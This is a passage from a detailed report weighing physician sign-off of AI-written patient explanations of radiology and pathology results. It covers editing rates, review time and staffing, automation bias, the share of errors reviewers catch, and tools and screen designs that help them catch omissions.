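The Emory study is the most recent test of radiologist review with a fairly modern model. Hanzhou Li, a resident physician, and colleagues enrolled 100 outpatients in summer 2025, before their scheduled scans. Each patient later received a login to a web application with a GPT-5 explanation of their report, clickable medical terms, and a short AI-generated video.

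The application made the video only after radiologists on the research team had edited the text. This order is sensible because one correction fixes both versions, though any error the radiologists miss will also appear in both.

According to RT Medical, patients' median rating of how well they understood their reports rose from 4 out of 5 before the study to 5 afterwards, and 48% of patients picked the written explanations as the most helpful feature. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Patients also rated their own understanding, so the study can't show whether those who felt they understood their reports actually did.

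The researchers also asked patients how they would feel about AI explanations that no physician had edited. In total, 54% said they would be comfortable (28% somewhat and 26% very), and 46% did not. This is weak evidence for either direct release or sign-off, because the patients had read only edited explanations and were guessing what unedited ones would be like. A patient's comfort is also poor evidence that a text is accurate.

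### The Vermont trial and what reviewers take out

Berigan, Short and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension*, ran a randomized trial with 99 patients in Vermont. All could read the standard report in MyChart. One group had only that report, a second also got an explanation written by Google's Gemini, and a third also got a report from Scanslated, a commercial service for patient-friendly reports. The fourth group got all three.

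The odds of reporting a higher level of understanding were about three times as high for patients with the Scanslated report as for those with the standard report alone, and about five times as high for patients with both additions. AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*, a news article on the trial, gives no such figure for Gemini alone. Each group had only about 25 patients, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. Two of the trial's eight authors also held positions at Scanslated.

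For a hospital planning sign-off, the trial's most useful finding is that 41 of the 51 Gemini explanations patients received (80%) needed changes before release. AuntMinnie's article does not identify who made the changes. Both radiologists and family doctors co-wrote the trial paper, so it isn't clear which kind of reviewer the 80% applies to.

The editors usually removed suggestions about prognosis, treatment or cause. These suggestions may be correct, so the 80% isn't an error rate. A radiologist may delete treatment advice because the ordering clinician decides on treatment, but that clinician may want the explanation to mention it. The Emory radiologists also removed text far more often than they added it. Specialist sign-off will therefore tend to produce explanations that stay close to the report and leave the patient to ask what happens next.

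Editing also contributed to median delays of 2.94 to 4.21 days before patients received the simplified report, according to *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*. In Vermont, many patients had presumably read the original report days before the explanation arrived. A radiologist could approve the explanation together with the report, but only if the draft is ready by then and needs little editing.

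An 80% editing rate is avoidable. The same review describes prospective studies in oncology clinics and among Dutch outpatients in which explanations typically needed only minor edits. According to the review, feasibility and turnaround depended on how complex the reports were and how strict each institution was, and workflow design mattered more than the choice of model. A hospital can avoid much of the editing by deciding in advance which statements it doesn't want and telling the model in the prompt to leave them out. Reviewers can then spend their time on errors instead of repeatedly deleting the same kind of sentence.

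### Pathology

Pathology has the most to gain from clearer reports, but it also has the least evidence about who should check them. Mirza cites a randomized study in which 2,238 adults read a prostate biopsy report and said whether it showed cancer. Of those who read a standard report, 39% answered correctly, compared with 93% of those who read a patient-centered version with the same findings.

Stanford's tool covers pathology, but the survey drew only two comments on that use, both neutral, and one respondent had too little experience to judge. By June 2025, the hospital had extended its trial to dermatology and gastroenterology. Sharp expected the drafts to be especially useful for common, fairly simple reports, such as those on colon polyps and minor skin excisions. Stanford had not yet tried the tool in oncology or hematology, where the pathology is more complex. It also planned to have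 its pathologists help refine the prompts, which is reasonable because better prompts improve all the drafts, and the ordering clinician still reads each one.

Duke Health has pathologists do more of their work in advance. In July 2025, it launched patient-friendly pathology reports, in which software links the terms in a patient's report to explanations and diagrams created by board-certified experts. In the first two and a half months, patients viewed 7,061 of these reports and spent 414 hours on them, or about three and a half minutes per report, according to Duke Pathology's *New Patient-Friendly Pathology Reports Transform Patients' Access to Information*. Approving a definition once takes much less work than approving every explanation, and a fixed definition can't contain an invented finding. But even if every definition is correct, patients may still be unsure what the report as a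 whole means for them, and the expert who wrote a definition has not checked that it fits a particular patient's case.

Even among specialists, the outcome of a review may depend on who does it. Franco, Leussa and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Patient Comprehension and Risk Perception*, surveyed 33 gastrointestinal pathologists about a single ChatGPT explanation of a colonoscopy pathology report. About 36% said it omitted key clinical details, and 26% said it contained misleading content. Since they all judged the same text, the pathologists who didn't report omissions either missed them or thought them unimportant.

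ChatGPT had also rated how concerned the patient should be at 6 out of 10, while the pathologists' average rating was 2.75. Of 208 patients, 83% found the explanation beneficial, so patients' approval would not have revealed that ChatGPT had overstated the concern. Before starting sign-off, a hospital should have its reviewers mark the same 20 or 30 drafts and discuss where they disagree. Otherwise, whether a patient gets a corrected explanation will depend on which pathologist is on duty.

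### The review screen

Reviewers can find an omission only by comparing the draft with the original, so the screen should show both together. Epic's record system can already do this for ordinary result comments. Houston Methodist's *All Providers*, a notice to the hospital's clinicians, describes a sidebar that keeps the comment open while the clinician reads the result or anything else in the chart. The clinician can release the result to MyChart from the same screen. If the draft opens in a window that covers the report, the reviewer has to compare the two from memory and can easily miss small details such as "left" and "right".

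The reviewer needs to see the information the model used to write the draft. If the model used only a CT report, the reviewer needs only that report. One Stanford clinician liked that the tool brought up the patient's earlier results, but if a draft says a value has risen since last year, the reviewer has to check last year's value. Ideally, the screen would display each earlier result that the draft mentions.

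A second design choice is whether the draft is already in the message box when the clinician opens it. Stanford modeled its tool on an earlier one, and *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes how that earlier tool drafted replies to patients' messages. It displayed the draft next to the patient's message and let the clinician start with the draft or with a blank reply, so the clinician had to choose the AI text before sending it. If the box is already full and the "send" button is active, a busy clinician can approve a draft with one click without reading it. An extra click does not prove that anyone has read the draft, but it does record which messages began as AI text, and a hospital needs that information to compare them with the others.

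The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a draft. At Stanford, an unreviewed draft does not go out, and the patient has only the original result. This default is safer given the model's errors, but it can leave many patients without an explanation. In the pilot, half of the doctors did not use the tool consistently. A hospital that adopts sign-off should track the share of results that get an approved explanation and how long patients wait for one.

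To shorten the wait, a hospital can pass an unreviewed draft to a covering clinician after a day or two. That clinician may not know the patient but can still compare the draft with the report. The hospital can instead release the draft automatically when the time runs out. This is direct release for any result clinicians don't review in time, and the hospital should judge the safety of those explanations by the same standard. The unreviewed results may well be the difficult ones, because clinicians can review the simple ones quickly.

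The system should keep both the model's draft and the version the clinician sent, so the hospital can see what its reviewers change and how often they change nothing. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* recommends storing the explanation with the date and the model version, and keeping the prompt in an audit log. If a reviewer has sent 500 drafts in a row without an edit, someone should check a sample of them against the original reports.

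## How much time review takes

Checking an AI explanation probably takes between 30 seconds and two minutes, but this is an estimate. No published study appears to have timed a radiologist checking one, and probably none has timed a pathologist. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* lists the effect on radiologists' workload as a question that still needs research. The best measurements come from a similar task, editing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, where the drafts have saved clinicians little or no time overall.

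If each report took one minute to review, a hospital with 200,000 reports a year would need about 3,300 hours of review, or nearly two full-time posts. How much of that is extra work depends on what the reviewer did before.

### Work replaced and work added

An ordering clinician who already writes a comment on every result can edit a draft instead, and may save time. A radiologist who writes nothing for patients has no writing to replace, so every second of review is added work. Many ordering clinicians are somewhere in between, because they comment on some results and not others:

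change in time per result = time to review a draft − (share of results that already got a comment × time to write one)

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewing a draft takes 60 seconds and writing a comment takes 120.

| Results that already got a comment | Change per result | Change over 200,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 seconds saved | 3,333 hours saved |
| Half | None | None |
| One in five | 36 seconds added | 2,000 hours added |
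| None (the radiologist's position) | 60 seconds added | 3,333 hours added |

The saving in the first row is close to what Stanford's clinicians thought they saved per result, but well above Memorial Hermann's nine seconds. The Stanford researchers want future evaluations to measure time spent and message volume, according to quotes in Radiology Business' *Primary care providers embrace AI-generated imaging results explanations*.

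A hospital should budget for the added hours in the lower rows as a new service and not expect savings from the drafts to cover the cost.

### What hospitals measured

In the summer of 2023, Stanford tested GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' portal messages. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* compares the five weeks before the pilot with the five weeks of the pilot for 162 clinicians, using times from the record system's logs. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average. They spent about 260 seconds on each reply before the pilot, and their total, reading and writing times did not change significantly during it.

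This is weaker evidence against drafts than it looks. A quarter of the replies had no draft, and clinicians ignored most of the drafts they did get, so they used one in only about 15% of all replies. If each used draft had saved 30 seconds, the average time per reply would have dropped by 4 or 5 seconds, which the pilot was too small to detect. But a hospital can't expect to save much time with drafts that clinicians rarely use.

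The clinicians did feel less burdened, although that doesn't show they saved time. Among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion fell too. Editing may be less tiring than writing, even when it takes as long. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

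Later studies of message drafts have mostly shown the same pattern. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 primary care replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. In another study in the review, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work.

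AI drafts have saved more time on longer documents. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies of AI documentation tools, all of which counted the time clinicians spent editing, and found a significant saving. The results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that some small studies that found no saving may not have been published. In one study cited in *Validating Digital Scribes*, 21 clinicians took a median of 186 seconds to write a summary with AI help and 202 seconds without it, a saving of 8%. A result comment is usually shorter than a clinical note, so an AI draft replaces less writing.

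### How much editing the drafts need

A Dartmouth team estimated the amount of editing without timing anyone. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A second language model acted as judge:

1. The judge takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. If it finds none, the sentence counts as something the clinician would have to add.
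2. Whatever remains in the draft without a match counts as something the clinician would have to delete.
3. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A score of 1 would mean that the draft needed no editing, and 0 would mean that it was no help. The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the elements of a good reply, scored 0.26, which the team interprets as a 26% reduction in editing. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the draft text matched anything in the clinicians' replies.

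The study's scores come from test sets of 100 to 300 messages, and Gemini's comes from 100 partly synthetic ones. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes the study as an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, but that was the size of the whole data pool, nearly all of which the team set aside for training models.

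The score also makes the drafts look worse than they are. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24, so Gemini's drafts were about as close to what a clinician wanted as a colleague's reply was. Much of the editing is therefore a matter of personal preference, and a busy clinician might leave an acceptable draft unedited. The score also counts deleting a sentence the same as writing one, although writing takes longer.

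Explanations of test results should need less editing than replies to messages. A model drafting a reply has to predict what the clinician would ask or recommend next, while a model drafting an explanation can work from a finished report. The Emory radiologists, for example, mostly deleted text. Patient Care Online reports that the Dartmouth team plans to measure actual editing time next.

*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of the editing effort for a text much closer to an AI explanation. A molecular tumor board is a group of specialists who use the genetic findings from a patient's tumor to recommend treatment. The study used Llama 3.3 70B to turn the board's written records into plain-language letters. Seven oncologists in Essen, Germany, judged how much effort it would take to make each of 50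 letters suitable for patients, with two of them rating each letter.

| Expected editing effort | Share of the 100 ratings |
|---|---|
| Very low or low | 52% |
| Medium | 24% |
| High or very high | 24% |

The oncologists' median rating of the effort they expected editing to take was 2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Nobody timed them making the edits.

A letter that needs little editing can still contain an error that could harm the patient. Pakull and colleagues ran the same 25 cases through two prompts, only one of which included an example letter. With the example, the number of letters with such an error rose from 5 to 10, partly because the model copied drugs and clinical trials from the example into other patients' letters. The median rating of editing effort rose only from 2.5 to 3. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern makes sense because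 a reviewer who notices a wrong drug name can correct it in seconds.

Most of the work of review is finding the errors. The oncologists found errors in 16% of the paragraphs they checked, but they had to read every paragraph to find them. The team had reduced this reading by putting standard passages into a fixed template, so the oncologists had to check only what the model wrote. A hospital could do the same with sentences such as those that tell patients whom to call.

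### Why the explanations are often longer than the reports

Simplified reports are often longer than the originals because the model adds definitions, explanations and comparisons. Alabed and colleagues warn that the extra length can overload patients and adds to reviewers' work.

In the invented nodule report, for example, the impression has 26 words and the correct explanation has 70. "Indeterminate" becomes "this scan cannot show for certain what yours is," and "pleural effusion" becomes "fluid around your lungs." Medical terms are compact because doctors already know what they mean, so an explanation without them needs more words.

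At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, a reviewer would need about 18 seconds to read the explanation and 6 or 7 to read the impression. Checking takes longer than reading because the reviewer has to go back and forth between the two texts. A radiologist who reviews the explanation right after writing the report, rather than two days later, may not need to reread the report, which is another reason to do both in one sitting.

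Explanations can be shorter than the originals. In Essen, an experienced oncologist's letters to patients averaged 558 words, compared with 882 for the board's records. Reading a letter and a record of those lengths would still take six minutes. A hospital can ask the model for shorter explanations, but it has to decide which findings the model may leave out. Reviewers who don't know what the hospital decided may spend time putting minor findings back in.

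### Staffing for 200,000 reports a year

The average review time depends on how long it takes to compare the texts and how often the reviewer has to change something:

average review time = time to read and compare + (share of drafts edited × time per edit)

Suppose comparing the texts takes 25 seconds and an edit takes another 45. The average review then takes about 30 seconds if reviewers edit 10% of drafts and about 60 seconds if they edit 80%. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reports roughly this range of edit rates, from under 10% in observational studies to 80% in the Vermont trial. Long cancer reports could easily take two minutes or more.

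| Average review time | Hours a year for 200,000 reports | Full-time posts, at 1,800 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1,667 | 0.9 |
| 60 seconds | 3,333 | 1.9 |
| 120 seconds | 6,667 | 3.7 |

These figures assume that each reviewer spends 1,800 hours a year on review alone. Breaks, meetings and switching between tasks would raise the number of posts needed.

Alabed and colleagues think the added workload might make sign-off impractical in most radiology settings. A department that produces 200,000 reports a year may be able to afford two posts, but it also has to find the radiologists. Tasneem and colleagues point out that radiology already faces rising demand.

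The burden is greatest for quick scans. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* reports that five radiologists took an average of 34.2 seconds to read a chest X-ray without AI help and 19.8 seconds with AI-drafted radiology reports. A 30-second review of the patient's explanation would nearly double the unaided reading time, and would take longer than the roughly 14 seconds the AI drafts saved. A CT or MRI scan generally takes much longer to read, so an extra minute matters less.

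Many patients may never open the explanations that radiologists have approved. AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension* covers a study that used a language-classification tool to produce simplified, interactive web versions of reports on children's scans. Access rates were 19.7% for MRI, 18.9% for CT and 5.4% for X-rays. At those rates, spending one minute reviewing every explanation would take about five minutes of radiologist time for each CT explanation that a family opens, and more than 18 minutes for each X-ray explanation. Families might read more explanations if they appeared above the report instead of in a separate format.

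A hospital could save most of this time by reviewing an explanation only after the patient asks for it. The patient would have to wait for the review, but the hospital would not pay radiologists to check explanations that nobody reads.

The hours also have to be weighed against the errors that reviewers correct. At the pooled rate of 0.9%, about 1,800 of 200,000 explanations would contain a clinically significant error. If each review took one minute and reviewers caught 75% of these errors, they would spend about two and a half hours for each one caught. If they caught only 30%, they would spend more than six hours for each.

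### Days in the queue

*Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* describes a multicenter study in which a model took 9 to 24 seconds to translate a report. In the Vermont trial, explanations reached patients after a median delay of three to four days. If a review takes a minute or two, most of that delay was probably time when nobody was working on the explanation.

A hospital with 200,000 reports a year produces about 550 a day. If explanations wait an average of three days for approval, about 1,650 will be waiting at any time. Adding reviewers shortens the queue only if they work when the explanations arrive. If reports arrive evenly through the week, a team that works only on weekdays starts Monday with about 1,100 explanations from the weekend. Reviewing those at a minute each takes more than 18 hours of work.

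Waiting also makes the explanation less useful, though the hospital still pays for the review. By the time the explanation arrives, most portal users will have read the result without it, and a worried patient may have called the office.

An explanation doesn't have to wait in a review queue if the radiologist approves it together with the report. If the ordering clinician reviews the explanations, the hospital can put results with a recommended follow-up or an urgent finding first. It should track the longest waits as well as the median, because some explanations can wait two weeks even when the median is one day.

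### Savings from fewer calls and messages

Clear explanations may prevent some calls and messages, which can offset the time spent on review. Stanford's clinicians spent about 260 seconds on each message reply before the 2023 pilot. At that rate, the explanations would have to prevent about 12 messages per 100 reports to offset 30-second reviews, about 23 to offset one-minute reviews, and about 46 to offset two-minute reviews.

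Few hospitals are likely to prevent 23 messages per 100 reports, the number needed to offset the time spent on review. If 10 in 100 reports lead to a message and explanations prevent 32% of those messages, the reduction that Memorial Hermann reported, a hospital with 200,000 reports would avoid 6,400 messages. That would save about 460 hours, compared with 3,333 hours of review. Even preventing all 20,000 messages would save only about 1,440 hours. Phone calls could change the result, because a ten-minute call takes more than twice as long as a message.

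If radiologists review the explanations, most of this time saving goes to the ordering clinicians and their nurses, so a hospital has to count both departments' hours to find the net effect on staff time.

Any such savings come from the explanation itself, so direct release could produce them too, possibly sooner because patients would not have to wait for review. A hospital choosing between sign-off and direct release should therefore count them for both options. The only savings it can attribute to review are the calls and follow-up work that uncorrected errors would have caused.

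## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Reviewers probably miss a large share of the errors in AI explanations. In a 2025 simulation, physicians editing AI-drafted replies to patients corrected only a quarter to a third of the errors. They may do better with explanations of test results, because they can check the text against the report. In another study, clinicians who compared AI summaries with the source documents found about half of the omissions. Even at that rate, reviewers would spend nearly four hours for each clinically significant error they caught.

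### The simulation with planted errors

Biro and colleagues, a team from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, edited them as needed and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists all four:

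- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Five to seven of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) corrected each error. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis draft, and only one physician corrected all four drafts.

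Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty text unchanged. Another 20% to 40% edited the draft but left the error in. A high edit rate is therefore weak evidence that clinicians catch the errors.

A staff survey would not have revealed the problem either. After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% considered them safe to use, and 70% considered them accurate.

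The simulation was small. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true catch rate for that error could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. A different set of four errors might also have given quite different results. The physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies, so they may have been less careful than usual.

However, errors were far more common in the simulation, where 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, than they would be in practice. At the pooled rate of 0.9%, a clinician who reviews 20 explanations a day would see a clinically significant error about once every five or six working days. Biro and colleagues suspected that the many correct drafts in the simulation had made the physicians less vigilant, and a clinician who has just approved a hundred correct drafts may not read the next one very closely.

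### Checking an explanation against a report

The physicians in the simulation had to find most of the errors from their own medical knowledge. A parent's message doesn't mention ketoacidosis, for example, so the physician has to recognize it from the symptoms. If the nodule explanation leaves out the follow-up scan, the reviewer only has to notice that the report recommends one. Reviewers should therefore catch a larger share of omissions and false statements than the physicians did in the simulation. But to check a sentence that the model added from general knowledge, such as "Most nodules this small are harmless," the reviewer has to rely on medical knowledge, much as Biro's physicians did.

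In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to checking an explanation. Without software help, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries of medical documents. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, call that figure an optimistic upper bound on what clinicians find with the source alongside. Clinicians in a study know that someone is measuring their results, which is not the case in a busy clinic.

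Radiologists did better when they looked for errors in radiology reports themselves. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues inserted omissions, additions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions into 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report, so a careful check doesn't have to be slow. But the readers' task was to find errors, and they could spot many of these without a second document.

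Individual reviewers also differ widely. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 12 radiologists looked for words missing from reports. The best reader caught 92% of the omissions and the worst 42%. Even if a hospital's average catch rate is high, a few of its reviewers may therefore miss most errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Part of the explanation is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

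| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a hospital can't solve the problem just by assigning senior reviewers.

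Other experiments found a weaker effect. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. The experts abandoned an initially correct estimate because of wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. They had made their own estimates before seeing the advice, which may have protected them. A clinician who opens a finished AI explanation usually has no version of their own to compare it with.

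The same experiment tested time pressure. Rushed experts did not give in to wrong advice more often, but they followed it more closely when they did, so their errors were larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later paper, cautions that there may have been too few cases of automation bias to detect a change in its frequency. The experiment therefore does not establish that a reviewer with 15 seconds catches as many errors as one with 60.

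A draft can also influence a reviewer who edits it carefully. *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which six oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients. Each oncologist wrote 26 replies from scratch and then edited GPT-4 drafts for 26 other messages.

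The oncologists considered 58% of the drafts acceptable without edits. They judged that 7.1% could cause severe harm if left unedited, and that another 0.6% could cause death. When the study appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in 2024, Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organization, concluded that such drafts require a "doctor in the loop". The oncologists made heavier edits to the drafts they considered harmful. But Chen and colleagues did not plant errors, so the study can't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

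Its more useful finding for sign-off is that the edited replies closely resembled the drafts. Replies the oncologists wrote from scratch averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies also contained more general education than the oncologists' own replies and fewer direct clinical actions, such as telling the patient to come in. A doctor writing two sentences about the lung nodule would probably mention the follow-up scan, because it is the one thing the patient has to do, but a doctor editing a smooth draft that omits the scan may improve the wording and send it without adding the scan.

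Two oncologists who edited the same draft also agreed more closely on what to include than two who each wrote their own reply. Reviewers who start from the same draft may well miss the same errors, which would make a second reviewer less useful. Two reviewers who each caught 30% of errors would catch 51% together only if they caught them independently.

Newer models still make errors that reviewers have to find. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts in the 2026 Dartmouth study often included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

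### Why omissions are hard to see

A reviewer checking the faulty nodule explanation might naturally start with the explanation and look for each sentence in the report:

1. "A small spot, about 7 millimeters across, in the upper part of your right lung" matches the report.
2. "Most are harmless" is not in the report, but it is a reasonable general statement.
3. "No enlarged lymph nodes and no fluid around your lungs" matches the report.

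The reviewer has now checked every medical statement in the explanation and found nothing wrong. The reviewer will notice the missing scan only by also checking each sentence of the report against the explanation, because nothing in the explanation matches "Recommend follow-up chest CT in 6 to 12 months." Reviewers should therefore start with the report, and a hospital can teach them this at almost no cost.

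In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from research on AI-written clinical notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. But the evidence that people find omissions harder to catch than other errors is mixed. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in Biro's simulation caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and objective errors. The physicians missed so many errors of both kinds that the simulation may be a poor guide to how reviewers perform when they have a report to compare.

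Language models detect false or added content more reliably than omissions. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error, and measured how often a model scored the faulty note lower. Across eight ways of asking, the models did so for 79% to 94% of the notes with false or added content, but only for 50% to 63% of the notes with an omission. Guessing would give 50%. A hospital that asks a second model whether anything is wrong with the drafts will therefore catch few omissions.

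### Errors left after review, and hours per error caught

The error rate after review is the drafts' error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. At the pooled rate, 100,000 explanations contain 900 clinically significant errors. If reviewers caught 25% to 35% of them, they would correct 225 to 315, and 585 to 675 would still reach patients.

The cost of each correction follows from the same figures:

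hours per error caught = hours per review ÷ (error rate of the drafts × catch rate)

If a review takes 60 seconds, 100,000 reviews take 1,667 hours. Clinicians then spend between five and seven and a half hours for each error they catch. A higher catch rate reduces both that time and the number of errors left.

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Errors left, out of 900 | Hours per error caught |
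|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Biro's simulation, lowest | 675 | 7.4 |
| 35% | Biro's simulation, highest | 585 | 5.3 |
| 50% | Omissions in AI summaries, Bedi and colleagues | 450 | 3.7 |
| 80% | Errors inserted into radiology reports, lower figure | 180 | 2.3 |

Both inputs are weak. The 0.9% error rate comes from two studies of an outdated model, and none of the catch rates was measured in clinicians reviewing AI explanations in routine care. The 50% row is probably the most relevant, because those clinicians compared a summary with its source, but it covers only omissions. Catching 80% of errors might also take more than 60 seconds per report. At two minutes per report, clinicians would spend 4.6 hours for each error caught.

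The error rate of the drafts matters as much as the catch rate. If a newer model halved the error rate to 0.45%, fewer errors would reach patients, but at Biro's catch rates it would take roughly 11 to 15 hours of review to catch each one. Review is much more productive for cancer reports. It would take only 2.4 to 3.3 hours to catch each error, assuming two minutes per review and the Munich trial's lower figure of 4% for severe errors.

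Whether five hours is too much depends on the error. Many hospitals would gladly spend that long to prevent a patient from missing a scan that would find an early cancer, but they might not do so to correct an explanation that the patient's doctor was about to clarify by phone.

### How to raise the catch rate

The simplest improvement is the side-by-side review screen described earlier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so a screen that makes checking easier should help. This evidence is indirect, and the 50.4% figure in Bedi's study suggests that people still miss many omissions even when they have the source available.

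Software that marks the differences has better evidence behind it. Bedi and colleagues built a tool, CARE, that uses a second language model to compare a summary with its source:

1. The model rates how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it.
2. The tool puts a blue flag on source sentences that seem important but missing, and a red flag on summary sentences that the source doesn't seem to support.
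3. The hospital sets the thresholds for flagging with a sample of its own documents, so that the expected share of omissions without a flag stays below a limit it has chosen, such as 15%.

In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with a tool that flags them, and review time didn't increase. The 79.0% appears to include omissions that the tool flagged but the clinician didn't identify, because the clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%. The lower figure is safer for planning. If reviewers caught 60% of the 900 errors, 360 would remain, and each one caught would take about three hours.

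The tool seems better suited to short radiology reports than to long records. On chest X-ray reports, it flagged an average of about two out of eight source sentences and found 90% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labeled. On hospital records, it flagged more than 60% of the source, so it saves the reviewer hardly any reading.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict what clinicians include in their own summaries. The model lists important sentences that an AI summary has left out. In a review of 25 summaries, it listed about ten sentences for each, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. The check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. To adapt the method, a hospital would need many explanations written by clinicians. Old result comments might serve if they are detailed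 enough.

A simpler automated check is to have a model list the facts in the report and look for each one in the explanation. In Fox's tests on clinical notes, this worked better than asking for an overall judgment, but it detected only 25% to 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of correct notes. Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. The method may do better on radiology reports, since the nodule impression contains only a handful of facts, far fewer than a whole consultation.

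Information shown alongside an AI answer can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw an AI answer with its sources. When physicians had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong AI answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

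This is a particular problem for omissions. If the software linked each sentence of the faulty nodule explanation to the report, nearly all the links would be correct, and the explanation would look thoroughly checked. The screen should therefore highlight the parts of the report that have no match in the explanation.

Requiring reviewers to check the follow-up advice would target the omission most likely to harm the patient. Before approving the nodule explanation, the reviewer would have to enter the follow-up that the report recommends, in this case a CT in 6 to 12 months, and confirm that the explanation includes it. Typing the interval is better than ticking a box, which a reviewer can do without looking at the report. The evidence for this check is also indirect. Fox's models found more omissions when they had specific facts to check, and Chen's oncologists included fewer direct actions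 when they edited drafts. A hospital can rely less on the reviewer by having the software copy the recommendation from the report into a fixed line of the explanation.

A hospital can also assign people whose main job is checking. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) found that professional transcriptionists reduced the error rate in 217 notes from 7.4% to 0.4%. Physicians then reviewed and signed the notes, but reduced the rate only to 0.3%. Few errors remained for the physicians to find, and misheard words are easier to correct than a misleading explanation. But a trained checker could probably spot a missing scan or the wrong side of the body, and leave medical judgments to the clinician who signs off.

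A hospital can measure its own catch rate by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did. It would mix faulty drafts into the review queue, block the system from sending them to patients, and count how many the reviewers correct. About 80 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 30% to within ten percentage points. Adding one faulty draft for every 100 real ones would increase the workload by about 1% and roughly double the number of significant errors that reviewers see. Seeing more errors might also keep reviewers more alert, if Biro and colleagues are right that long runs of correct drafts reduce vigilance. Reviewers should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which drafts are faulty.

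## Direct release: products and hospital use

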